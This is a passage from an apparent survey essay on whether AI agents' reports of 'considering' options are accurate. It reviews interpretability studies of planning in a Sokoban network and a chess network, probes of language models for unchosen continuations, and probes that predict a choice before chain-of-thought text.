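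Song and colleagues define introspection by privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger, which a person can know about without watching what she eats. For an AI system, Song and colleagues require a process that gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any third party could with the same amount of computation or less. Without the limit on computation, a third party with the weights could recompute everything the model did. The temperature case fails this test, since anyone can read the sentence about elephants and guess the temperature.

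On a strict reading, self-simulation also fails to count as privileged access, because a third party can put the agent at the junction and watch which door it takes. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite Binder's results as evidence of privileged access, so it is unclear how much a third party is allowed to do with the model.

They also give a counterexample to their own definition. If a model had a shortcut for reporting the value of one neuron, it would have privileged access to that value, but few people would call this introspection. They suggest excluding such low-level states. That exclusion doesn't cover a case from Singh and colleagues, in which a system prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal vector passes a threshold. The report could be reliable, take little computation and be directly caused by the internal state, even though the system only detects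 that a threshold has been passed, as a smoke alarm does.

Singh and colleagues think that introspection in a strong sense also needs a state that represents another state as such. They admit they have no direct test for this, but they list signs of it. Suppose researchers think a feature in a network means "I am undecided". It should be active when the agent is undecided between job offers as well as between doors. It should affect what the agent does next, for example by making it look for more information. And researchers should be able to distinguish it from mere cues, such as a long prompt.

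The claims in the agent's sentence need different kinds of access. The agent can report the interface's menu by reading the list of commands in its prompt, without introspection. For claims about the agent's policy, *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of introspection. A model has policy introspection if it can directly compute some function f(π(a | s), s) of its own policy, such as the 0.03 probability of going right. Mechanistic introspection can also involve the weights θ, as in f(θ, π(a | s), s), so it can cover how the network reached those probabilities. The process claim needs the mechanistic kind, because an agent that follows a habit can have the same policy at this junction as one that compares the doors.

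### Human words for a system that may have no experience

People learned to use "considered", "chose" and "meant" to describe what people do. On the strict reading, these words describe conscious acts, so "I considered both" is false if the agent has no experience, however the network arrived at the move. On the functional reading, they describe what a process does, so the agent considered both doors if it represented each one and compared them in a way that determined where it went.

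Comșa and Shanahan distinguish the experience that people report from the process that produces the report, and they apply "introspection" to models only in the second sense. They consider a model's account of how it wrote a poem about elephants. Interpreted charitably, "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might correspond to activations that represent those characteristics. "Making minor adjustments" might fit a model that drafts in a chain of thought, though this one didn't. The claim that it read the poem aloud is false even when interpreted charitably.

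The functional reading is risky because someone can nearly always find a process that fits the words afterwards. Comșa and Shanahan don't accept the model's account of how it wrote the poem as introspection, even where such a match exists, because imitation explains the words better. Researchers can reduce the risk by stating in advance what would make each claim false, as the first table does.

On the strict reading, considering requires experience, so none of the measurements in the first table can show that an agent considered anything, and its report of considering stays unverified until someone settles whether it is conscious. People already say that a chess program considers thousands of moves without meaning that it feels anything, so the functional reading is reasonable for the process claim. The menu claim barely depends on whether the agent has experience, since options can be available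 to a system without it.

"Meant to" is harder to assess, because people disagree about whether an intention needs more than a state that represents an action and leads to it. The functional reading doesn't capture "It felt as if I could go either way", because that sentence is about an experience. It can't be true of an agent that has no experiences, even if the agent's policy was split evenly between the doors.

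Denials of choosing need the same care. An agent might write, "I didn't consider anything, I only predicted the next token." If the agent has no experience, "I didn't consider anything" is true on the strict reading. On the functional reading, the agent with the 0.97 policy would be wrong to write this, because changing the prize behind either door changed where it was likely to go.

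## How game-playing networks represent moves they might make

An agent that writes "I considered both doors" is wrong if it never internally represented the door it didn't take. Games are a good place to look for such representations because the rules fix which moves are legal and what each one leads to. Networks that play Sokoban or chess output only moves, so they can show what agents learn to represent about their possible moves, but they have no self-reports to check.

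### An agent that pushes boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes, usually four, onto the same number of target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Researchers have studied one Sokoban agent especially closely, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is a recurrent network, meaning it carries an internal state from one move to the next. The version researchers study most has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid and updates them using the numbers for nearby squares. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick".

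The agent's training was model-free, meaning its programmers gave it rewards but no model of what a push does and no procedure for searching through moves. The trained agent may still have learned to work out the consequences of its moves when choosing between them.

The behaviour of one recurrent network that plays Sokoban suggested that it had learned to plan. It performs about as well as agents with built-in search, such as MuZero, and can handle levels with more boxes than its training levels had. It also solves more levels if it has to stand still at the start. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured a gain of 4.7% from six of these "thinking steps". But a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

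Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the network's internals in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. These requirements roughly match content, process and guidance.

The researchers guessed that the agent stores its plan square by square. For each square, they asked in which direction the agent will next push a box off it, and from which direction the agent will next step onto it. Each answer is up, down, left, right or never. Suppose a box is going to move two squares to the right and then one up. For the first question, the two squares it leaves to the right are labeled "right", the square where it turns is labeled "up", and the square where it stops is labeled "never".

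A linear probe then had to predict each label from one layer's 32 numbers for that square. Since most squares get "never", a probe could be highly accurate by always giving that answer, so Bush and colleagues used the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the label "up", P is the share of the probe's "up" answers that are right, and R is the share of the true "up" squares that the probe finds. In the second layer, the probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on the four push directions and between 0.82 and 0.83 on the four directions of the agent's own steps.

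A linear probe with 160 weights is unlikely to be able to work out the route itself from a copy of the board in the activations. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it scored 0 on three of the push directions and 0.31 on the fourth.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the baseline gets only one square as input, while the agent's activations for that square can carry information from the whole board. When both probes were given a three-by-three window, the baseline scored 0.40 to 0.42 and the probe on the activations scored 0.93 to 0.94. Even larger windows helped the baseline much more than the other probe. These results are good evidence that the network, rather than the probe, combines information about the distant walls, boxes and targets that determine a route.

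A high score on these probes shows only that the agent represents the route it will take, because the labels come from what the agent went on to do. If the agent briefly represents a different route and the probe detects it correctly, that reading counts as a mistake.

### Routes that appear and then vanish

Bush and colleagues decoded the agent's plans at each tick to see how they form. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 ticks before it could move. The F1 score rose over these ticks, meaning that the decoded plans matched the agent's later behaviour more closely. In the examples they show, routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets until they meet.

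Some routes appear in the decoded plan and then disappear. In one level, a box's planned route first runs down a corridor to a nearby target. The route is short, but the box would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and target. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaces it. In other levels, two boxes are first assigned to the same target, then one is redirected. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, a new route appeared. When they opened a shortcut by removing a wall, the plan sometimes did not change.

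Eighty corridor levels tested whether the agent needs more ticks when a level requires more search. Each level has a box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. The obvious move, pushing the first box onto the nearer target, blocks the corridor. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridors were 2 squares long and three when they were 14 squares long. In examples with long corridors, the decoded plan at first includes the obvious push, then drops it once a route built backward from the far end reaches the entrance.

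This is close to the test for process that Sion proposes. It also suggests the agent represents a rejected alternative, at least for a few ticks. But the vanishing routes come from selected examples in hand-made levels, and a probe that is sometimes wrong could show a route the agent never represented.

The agent can also extend several routes during one tick, whereas standard planning programs extend one position at a time. Bush and colleagues call the agent's method parallel planning. In their examples, the routes belong to different boxes or targets, and the agent can carry out all of them, so it isn't choosing between them. Parallel planning in this sense is evidence about how the network computes a plan, but not that it represents options it will reject.

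### Steering the plan

To test whether they could steer the agent, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

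| Layer changed | Walking: probe's vectors | Walking: control | Pushing: probe's vectors | Pushing: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control results varied widely between sets of vectors, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points for walking. The gap is still large in most rows, and in the examples the decoded plan also switched to the long way. How the agent represents a route therefore affects which route it takes.

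The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the agent compares the two routes, because adding "never" to the short way may remove it from consideration rather than make it look worse. Another experiment, on 200 levels similar to the corridor levels, comes closer to changing the agent's reason for a move. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps. Adding a vector for "the agent will step here" at the corridor's entrance let it solve levels it otherwise failed, because it no longer pushed the box where it blocked the way. The vector supplied information that a longer search would have found.

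### Two routes for one box

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a DRC agent on harder levels and got similar results. A probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they changed the activations so that the probe's output pointed in a new direction, the agent's action changed to match in 49.3% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any that didn't lead to an obvious dead end. The agent also sometimes walks in circles before it pushes a box, and its decoded plan changes 60% faster while it circles than at other times.

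They distinguished having a plan from searching, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating what each would lead to, and selecting the best. They saw the agent revise its plans, but found no alternative plans present at the same time and no stored value for comparing them. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in this sense.

Members of the same group later examined the network's weights and found rival plans after all. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 of the agent's channels. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. Many channels stand for a direction. For example, a strong activation in a "down" channel at a square means that the agent will push a box down from that square. The researchers could therefore read the plan without a probe.

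Work by Taufeeque and colleagues gives another answer to the objection about reconstruction. When they tried to predict each channel's activations from the current positions of things on the board, the correlation was below 20% for every channel. When they added the agent's future moves as predictors, the correlation averaged 66.4% for the channels that track boxes. Erasing what the 59 plan-related channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the agent's solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

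Changing these channels also redirected the agent more reliably than changing activations along a probe's direction did. For the agent's own movements, changing the channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe's direction. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The network builds a plan in roughly four steps:

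1. It marks a direction on a few squares next to each box and target.
2. Small grids of weights, called kernels, copy each mark to the next square along. Some extend a route forward from a box, others extend it backward from a target, and weaker ones add turns.
3. Walls produce negative activations. The same kernels pass these back along a route that has hit a wall, which erases part of the route and lets another grow.
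4. Where two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

The last step is the most relevant to unchosen alternatives. In one level, a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. At the first tick, both routes have similar activations on the box's square. Within a couple of moves, "down" has suppressed "right". When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

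So the agent represents the rejected route at the same time as the winning one, and in the same form. The two routes compete, and the result guides the box's movement. Two directions on one square don't always compete, though, because a separate group of long-term channels can hold a later push across the same square, and the competition doesn't affect these channels.

Whether the contest amounts to deliberation depends on what the activations measure. The network favours whichever route connects first or arrives with the stronger activation. Short routes usually connect first, so the agent can usually take the shorter route without comparing lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. It chose the shorter one when the longer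 route had three squares left to fill in and the shorter route still had two. A bias in the weights determines the choice between equal routes.

The agent can still erase a route because it runs into a wall. But when two routes both work, choosing between them is more like a race than a judgement about which is better. If this agent could describe the level with equal routes, it could fairly write "I compared both routes", but "I went down because that route was better" would be false.

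Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points. They can't yet explain how the agent switches between boxes, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the route. The DRC's layout mirrors the grid, which makes it easy to extend a route one square at a time, so other kinds of network may work differently.

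### One line of chess moves or several

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally uses a neural network to guide an explicit search. The network can also play without the search, by taking in a position and outputting a probability for each move in a single pass. It is a transformer that treats each square of the board as a language model treats a token.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether this network works out later moves before it picks the first one. They used hard puzzles that the network could solve, each with a single best line of at least three moves. Using activation patching, they found that in certain positions the squares of later moves in that line were unusually important for the network's output.

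Jenner and colleagues also traced how information moves between squares. One attention head carries it from the square where a later best move will land to the square where the current best move lands. They describe this as moving information backward in time. Other heads follow the ways pieces move and help compute what later moves would do. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

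The probe's score is the weakest of these results, because the best move depends only on the board, and the probe might partly work it out itself instead of reading it from the network. Patching avoids that problem and provides evidence of guidance, and the attention heads provide some evidence of process. But all these results concern the winning line. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles with one best line, and a network could represent every move of that line without representing any other first move.

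*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the interpretation. Its standard is what chess players call calculation, which means making moves in one's head and evaluating the resulting position. The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Following one line of moves forward can count as look-ahead, but not as search under Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, which requires rival plans.

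Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms at different distances. Cruz also finds that how the network looks ahead depends heavily on the position, and presents evidence that it considers several possible sequences of moves.

If that is right, the network represents moves that neither player will make, which would count as content about unchosen alternatives and perhaps also as process. Showing guidance would take a further experiment. Suppose the network rejects a sacrifice because the opponent has one good defence. A researcher would have to change only what the network represents about that defence and check whether the sacrifice becomes more likely.

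*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors override look-ahead in a chess-playing network. A prior here is a tendency to favour certain moves before evaluating their consequences. The network may therefore represent a winning sacrifice and where it leads, but still play the safe move that usually works in similar positions.

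## How language models represent actions and continuations they do not take

A Sokoban agent can only move up, down, left or right, so researchers know which alternatives to look for inside it. A language model could write any of thousands of tokens next, and most of the differences between them don't affect what it ends up doing. For example, it would probably choose the same door after writing "The left door looks promising" as after writing "The left door seems promising". Researchers therefore need to work out which alternatives would have changed the outcome before they can look for them in the activations.

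### Forking Paths Analysis

The resampling method that Bigelow and colleagues developed, Forking Paths Analysis, can find these alternatives. The model answers a prompt once, which gives a text called the base path. The researcher then resamples at every position in it, trying each likely next token in turn, and a language model extracts the final answers. The outcome distribution at position t is the weighted tally of these answers:

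o(t) = Σ_w p(w | x) · Σ_s p(s | x, w) · R(x, w, s)

Here x is the base path before position t, w is a token that could come next, and s is a sampled continuation. R is a list with a 1 for the final answer the text reaches and a 0 for every other answer.

Suppose the agent at the junction has written "The left door looks", and the next token is "promising" with probability 0.7 or "dark" with probability 0.3. After "promising", 99% of the weighted continuations end with the agent going left. After "dark", only 10% do. The probability of left at this position is

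0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.723

If the agent writes "promising", the probability jumps to about 0.99 at the next position. Bigelow and colleagues use the term "forking token" for a token that changes the outcome this much. To find these tokens automatically, they measure how far each outcome distribution is from the first one, then fit a statistical model to test for sudden jumps.

They applied the method to GPT-3.5 on seven kinds of task. On one question, the outcome distribution favoured the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until token 34, where it shifted sharply to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forking tokens are easy to understand. If a model asked to name the British head of state writes that the year is 2021, it will go on to name Queen Elizabeth, whereas "2024" leads to King Charles. But the outcome can also depend on a punctuation mark or the choice between "that" and "who".

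These odd cases have two possible explanations. The model may have no plan for its answer and effectively settle it token by token. Or it may represent two possible answers, each of which happens to go with different wording. Resampling can't distinguish between these explanations, and using it to analyse a single base path can take millions of tokens.

### Reading the outcome distribution from activations

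In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a linear probe can predict the outcome distribution from a model's activations at each token as it reasons. They used Llama-3.2 3B, a small open model, and ten algebra questions.

They scored the probes by Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ o(i) · ln(o(i) / q(i))

where o is the true distribution and q is the prediction. A perfect prediction scores 0. If the true probabilities are 72% left and 28% right, a prediction of 90% and 10% scores about 0.13. The probe on Llama's activations had an average loss of 0.11 at its eighth layer. Always predicting the most common answer had a loss of 0.85, and giving every answer the same probability had a loss of 1.53.

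A probe could do well here just by picking up what the text says, since anyone who reads "so this is a loss" can guess what sort of answer is coming. To control for what a capable model can extract from the text so far, Zur and colleagues ran the same text through a different model, Gemma-2 2B, and trained a probe to predict Llama's outcome distribution from Gemma's activations. This probe had a loss of 0.19. The gap between this loss and that of the probe trained on Llama's own activations suggests that Llama's activations contain some further information about what Llama in particular would go on to write.

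However, Gemma is the smaller model and may represent the argument less well. Ten questions is also a very small sample, and the probes' test positions came from the same texts as their training positions. Neighbouring positions usually have similar outcome distributions, so a probe can score well by identifying which stretch of text a position comes from. Both probes have this advantage, so it casts more doubt on their low losses than on the gap between them.

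Even a perfect probe of this kind would reveal little about how the model represents an option it didn't choose. It would show that the activations encode a 28% chance of going right, but not that they encode anything about what is behind the right-hand door.

Zur and colleagues also tried to steer Llama towards answers it wasn't heading for. In one problem, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the question is what the profit or loss would be at 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit. At token 114 Llama wrote "loss", and its outcome distribution shifted to a 3% loss. The researchers built a steering vector from 500 texts that ended in "3% profit" and 500 that ended in something else. They added it from each position onward and measured how much more often Llama reached "3% profit". Steering worked fairly well before token 114 and hardly at all after it. Across positions, its success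 correlated with the probability that Llama would have reached "3% profit" without steering (R = 0.57, both on a logarithmic scale).

They conclude that a model is easiest to steer while it is still uncertain. This part of the study covers only four examples, and the correlation comes from one answer to one of them. The correlation is also weak evidence that Llama represented the profit as an alternative. Once the text contains the word "loss", the text that follows builds on it, so steering towards "profit" with a vector becomes harder. This would be true even if Llama had carried no information about a profit beforehand.

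### The other correct route

A more direct test is to look for one particular alternative. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers to find a route between two points in a network whose connections the prompt lists in random order. Each puzzle has two correct routes and one incorrect decoy, which share no points except any fixed ends. The model writes one of the correct routes, and the researchers compared how strongly its activations from before it started writing were related to the other correct route and to the decoy.

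Activations contain too many numbers to compare directly, so the researchers trained a second network to compress them into a single code from a fixed list. They compressed the routes in the same way and measured the mutual information between the codes:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

This is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other, and it rises as the codes become more closely related. The table gives the information about the unused correct route divided by the information about the decoy. "Several tokens" means training also rewarded the model for predicting tokens beyond the next one.

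| Length of route | Trained to predict | Information ratio | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 points | several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 points | next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 points | several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the activations carry more information about the unused correct route than about the decoy. Elimination can't explain this, because ruling out the chosen route still leaves the unused correct route and the decoy to tell apart. Most likely, the network works out which connections lead to the goal before it writes, which identifies both correct routes. On the short puzzles, the activations were also more informative about the second point along the way than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal, which the Sokoban agent also does when it extends routes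 from its targets.

However, a ratio can be large even if both amounts are small. Mutual information is an average over many puzzles, so it can't show that the network represented the second route in any particular puzzle. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. They also didn't alter the information about the unused route to see whether the model's choice changed, so the experiment provides evidence that the model held this information, but not that the information guided its choice. These models only solved such puzzles, so a general-purpose language model may work differently.

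### Rhymes that are active before the line

A more concrete example comes from a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic researchers traced the last word back to features, which are patterns of activation that each tend to appear with one recognisable concept. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

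The researchers then suppressed some of these features. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, suppressing "rabbit" made the line end in "habit", and suppressing the feature for rhyming with "it" made it end in "jaguar". Interventions on the planned words had an effect only when made at the line break, and they could also change the words leading up to the rhyme. So the network had represented an alternative ending that it didn't use, and it switched to this ending when the researchers suppressed its first choice.

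They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that a planned word guides the line, but it isn't evidence about alternatives, because "green" was probably never a candidate in a poem that needed a rhyme for "light". *What's the plan?* finds that steering can change many models' rhymes or answers to questions, but a successful change doesn't show that the new word was already active. The suppression of "rabbit" is more informative because "habit" was active beforehand.

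The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may miss some plans. It is also unclear whether the model compares candidate words on their merits. "Rabbit" goes better with a carrot than "habit" does, but the model might have produced "rabbit" simply because the rhyme and the carrot both raised that word's activation.

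### A failed search for the rejected branch

"Habit" and the second correct route were both acceptable continuations. An agent that deliberates also needs information about options that turn out to be worse. Sion looked for such information in Gemma-4-31B, using prompts that describe small artificial worlds. Each world has two first actions, A and B, which lead into separate branches of arbitrarily named states and end in different rewards. The prompt lists the rules for moving between states, and the model has to output the letter of the better action.

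Three other models did little better than chance on the simplest worlds, so Sion dropped them. Gemma chose correctly in all 60 test worlds with two steps and in 48 of 60 with four steps. Gemma could therefore do the task, but these scores don't show how it did it.

Sion used a probe to look for the second state along the rejected branch. The original target was the last state, but in all 300 pilot worlds that state had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a probe could have found it by picking the smallest number. Sion built pairs of worlds in which the rejected branch differed but the best action was the same. The probe had to pick the right state out of six in both worlds of a pair, using the activations just before Gemma's answer. Random guessing would succeed about 2.8% of the time.

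Sion registered the pass mark in advance and ran the test once, on worlds not used in training. The probe scored 0.020, meaning it was right on 2% of the 293 pairs. A baseline that used only seven features of the prompt's text and Gemma's choice scored 0.195.

Later checks showed that the probe couldn't reliably identify even the state that the prompt listed as the result of the chosen action. The probe matched Gemma's activations to a fixed vector for each state's name, and the names were arbitrary. Sion replaced these vectors with the activations at each name's position in the prompt, and the score on development data rose to 0.688.

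But the probe's success was not evidence that Gemma represented the rejected branch, because the probe could have worked by elimination. In these worlds, only two states are two steps from the start, one on each branch, so identifying the state on the chosen branch also reveals the other, as with two doors. A decoder that used this method scored 0.818.

### Worlds that differ only where the agent doesn't go

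Sion redesigned the worlds so that elimination wouldn't work. The first state on the rejected branch now leads to two further states, K and M. In one world of each pair, K leads to a reward and M to a dead end, and in the other they are swapped. The best action, the chosen branch and the list of names are the same in both worlds. The probe has to predict whether K or M leads to the reward.

The order of the prompt matters too. The probe reads activations at the names K and M, which Sion put before the first line that differs between the two worlds. In this kind of model, the activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token, so the activations at K and M should be identical in both worlds. Sion checked 1,000 pairs and found that they matched exactly.

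It follows that no decoder can beat chance by using only the chosen action, the two names and the activations at those names:

1. All of these inputs are the same in both worlds of a pair.
2. A deterministic decoder therefore gives the same answer in both.
3. The correct answer is K in one world and M in the other.
4. So the decoder is right in at most one of the two worlds, and its accuracy over all the pairs is at most 0.5.

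Random guessing doesn't raise the average either. If the full probe reliably scores above 0.5, it must be using the activations just before Gemma's answer, which come after the lines that differ. Even then, Gemma could have worked backwards from the reward instead of simulating the rejected branch from its beginning.

In the redesign, the answer could at first be predicted from how often each name appeared, so Sion lengthened the dead ends until the counts matched. Sion had also planned to count a pair as a success only if the probe was right in both worlds, with chance at 0.25. But a decoder that always changes its answer between the two worlds gets both right half the time without any information about which is which, so Sion scored each world separately against a chance level of 0.5.

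An early version of the new probe failed a basic check, so Sion trained it on more worlds. The final version had these accuracies:

| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The first state on the chosen branch, out of 12 candidates | 0.886 |
| The continuation of the chosen branch | 0.756 |
| The continuation of the rejected branch, with the names before the changed lines | 0.521 |
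| The continuation of the rejected branch, with the names after the changed lines | 0.703 |

The score of 0.521 is statistically indistinguishable from guessing (p = 0.18). Its 95% interval, 0.480 to 0.557, is evidence against a strong signal of the kind this probe can detect. The first two rows make it unlikely that this probe was too weak to detect anything, as the original probe was.

Gemma may still have represented the rejected branch, since the result applies only to this kind of probe, at one layer, on the activations just before the answer. Some information about the branch seems to be readable when the names come after the changed lines (0.703 in the last row), although Sion's controls for this condition were exploratory. The test could also easily miss a weak signal. If the true accuracy were about 0.52, a further test with about 600 groups of related worlds would have only about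 a 35% chance of detecting it, so Sion didn't run one.

The task may also not require Gemma to keep this information. To choose between A and B, it has to work out which branch ends in the larger reward, and it can then discard the name of a state halfway along the worse branch. In the original worlds, a linear probe could read the difference between the two rewards quite accurately from the activations. Gemma might therefore represent how good the rejected option is without representing where it leads, as the agent with cached values does.

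The chosen branch seems easier to decode than the rejected one. In 26 groups of worlds where the activations at the names on the chosen branch were also identical, the probe scored 0.712. This difference would fit with other work that decodes a model's eventual answer before the model has written any reasoning. But Sion found the difference only after looking at the data and presents it as a hypothesis for a new study.

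### An agent that walks into a wall

A model can also have information about where an action leads and still take the wrong action. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step. In three of the failures the researchers examined, the agent tried to move into a wall and stayed where it was. When they asked the model about the same grid, it correctly answered that this direction was blocked.

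These cases look like content without guidance, but the model was asked the question in a separate run, and it may have worked out something in response that it hadn't worked out when it moved. Okcu and colleagues leave such answers out of their main measure for this reason. On a set of 33 difficult grid states, the model answered 93.9% of questions about walls correctly, so three correct answers in a row aren't surprising. An unlucky random draw is a less likely explanation for the moves, because in a sample of 1,276 decisions, the model always took the action that scored highest at the end of its reasoning.

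Their main measure, the belief-action gap, compares the action the agent took with the best action given the information in its activations:

R = max_a′ E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

Here a is the action taken, a′ ranges over all four moves, and g is the value to the agent of the position a move leads to. E is the average over the agent's possible positions, weighted by probabilities from probes. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is beside an opening in the wall and a 20% chance that it is one square short. Moving up is worth 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, while moving left is worth 0.5 in both. Moving up has an expected value of 0.8, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 0.3.

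The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes' exact accuracy in reading the agent's position on new states fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after it. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make the agent's actions more consistent with its information without making that information more precise.

The weakest part of this measure is g, because the researchers had to infer the agent's values from its own moves. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for picking one of the four moves at random. The gap before reasoning therefore measures the agent against values that hardly describe it, and some of the fall in the gap after reasoning may only reflect the inferred values fitting the agent better.

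They also tried to change the agent's move by editing its activations over the last 12 tokens of its reasoning, since a probe could tell from those activations how settled the choice was. Adding a vector for a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random vector of the same size did. Replacing the activations with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer, which is still much less control than researchers had over the Sokoban agents. Failed edits like these are only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information at these positions.

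## Whether the decision comes before the written deliberation

An agent may write a long chain of thought before it acts. At the junction, it might write ten sentences comparing the kitchen with the storeroom, then give the command for the left-hand door. Those sentences may have determined which door it took. Or the choice may have been fixed while the network processed the map, before it wrote any of them. The agent could also have begun with a leaning toward one door, which the text might strengthen or overturn.

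If the agent decided that early, its claim that it was undecided when it began to write would be false. Someone looking in the ten sentences for what made the agent go left also wouldn't find it there.

Several groups have found that a probe can predict a model's choice before the model writes anything. Getting from that result to an early decision takes several steps:

1. A probe can predict the choice from activations recorded before the text begins.
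2. It can do so because the activations encode the choice, or at least a leaning towards it, and not merely facts from which one could guess the choice.
3. The encoded leaning helps to cause the choice.
4. Nothing the model goes on to write is likely to change the choice.
5. So the model had decided before it wrote.

Suppose the map shows that the right-hand corridor has flooded. A probe that detects the word "flooded" would correctly predict left almost every time, even if the network hadn't yet used that fact for anything. The probe's accuracy therefore wouldn't show that the agent had decided.

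### Choices that a probe can predict before the text

Many language models can call outside software, such as a search engine, and have to decide whether to call it or reply directly. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in two small reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers trained a linear probe on the models' activations from just before the first token of the chain of thought.

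Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a similar probe on five small models trained to follow instructions but not specially trained in reasoning. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, looked at whether a model listening to a group conversation speaks up or stays silent.

All three papers report the AUC. For tool calls, this is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random case where the model called a tool than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

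| Choice | Models | AUC before the text |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool or not | Qwen3-4B, GLM-Z1-9B | above 0.90 in all four tests, above 0.95 in three |
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | five small models | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Is an action socially acceptable? | the same five | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | the same five | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | the same five | 0.688 to 0.878 |
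| Speak or stay silent | Qwen3-8B | 0.664 |

The probe tends to do well on tasks where a chain of thought adds little to the model's accuracy. Gemma 2 9B, one of the five models that Cox and colleagues tested, spotted anachronisms with 87.4% accuracy when it answered at once and 87.8% when it reasoned first. On logical deduction, reasoning raised its accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. The probe scored lowest on deduction for all five models.

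Much larger models show a similar pattern. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. At many points in each chain of thought, they used three methods to predict the model's final answer. A probe pooled the activations from all the tokens so far. Forced answering cut the text off and made the model answer immediately. A separate language model read the text so far and named the answer the reasoning had reached, if any.

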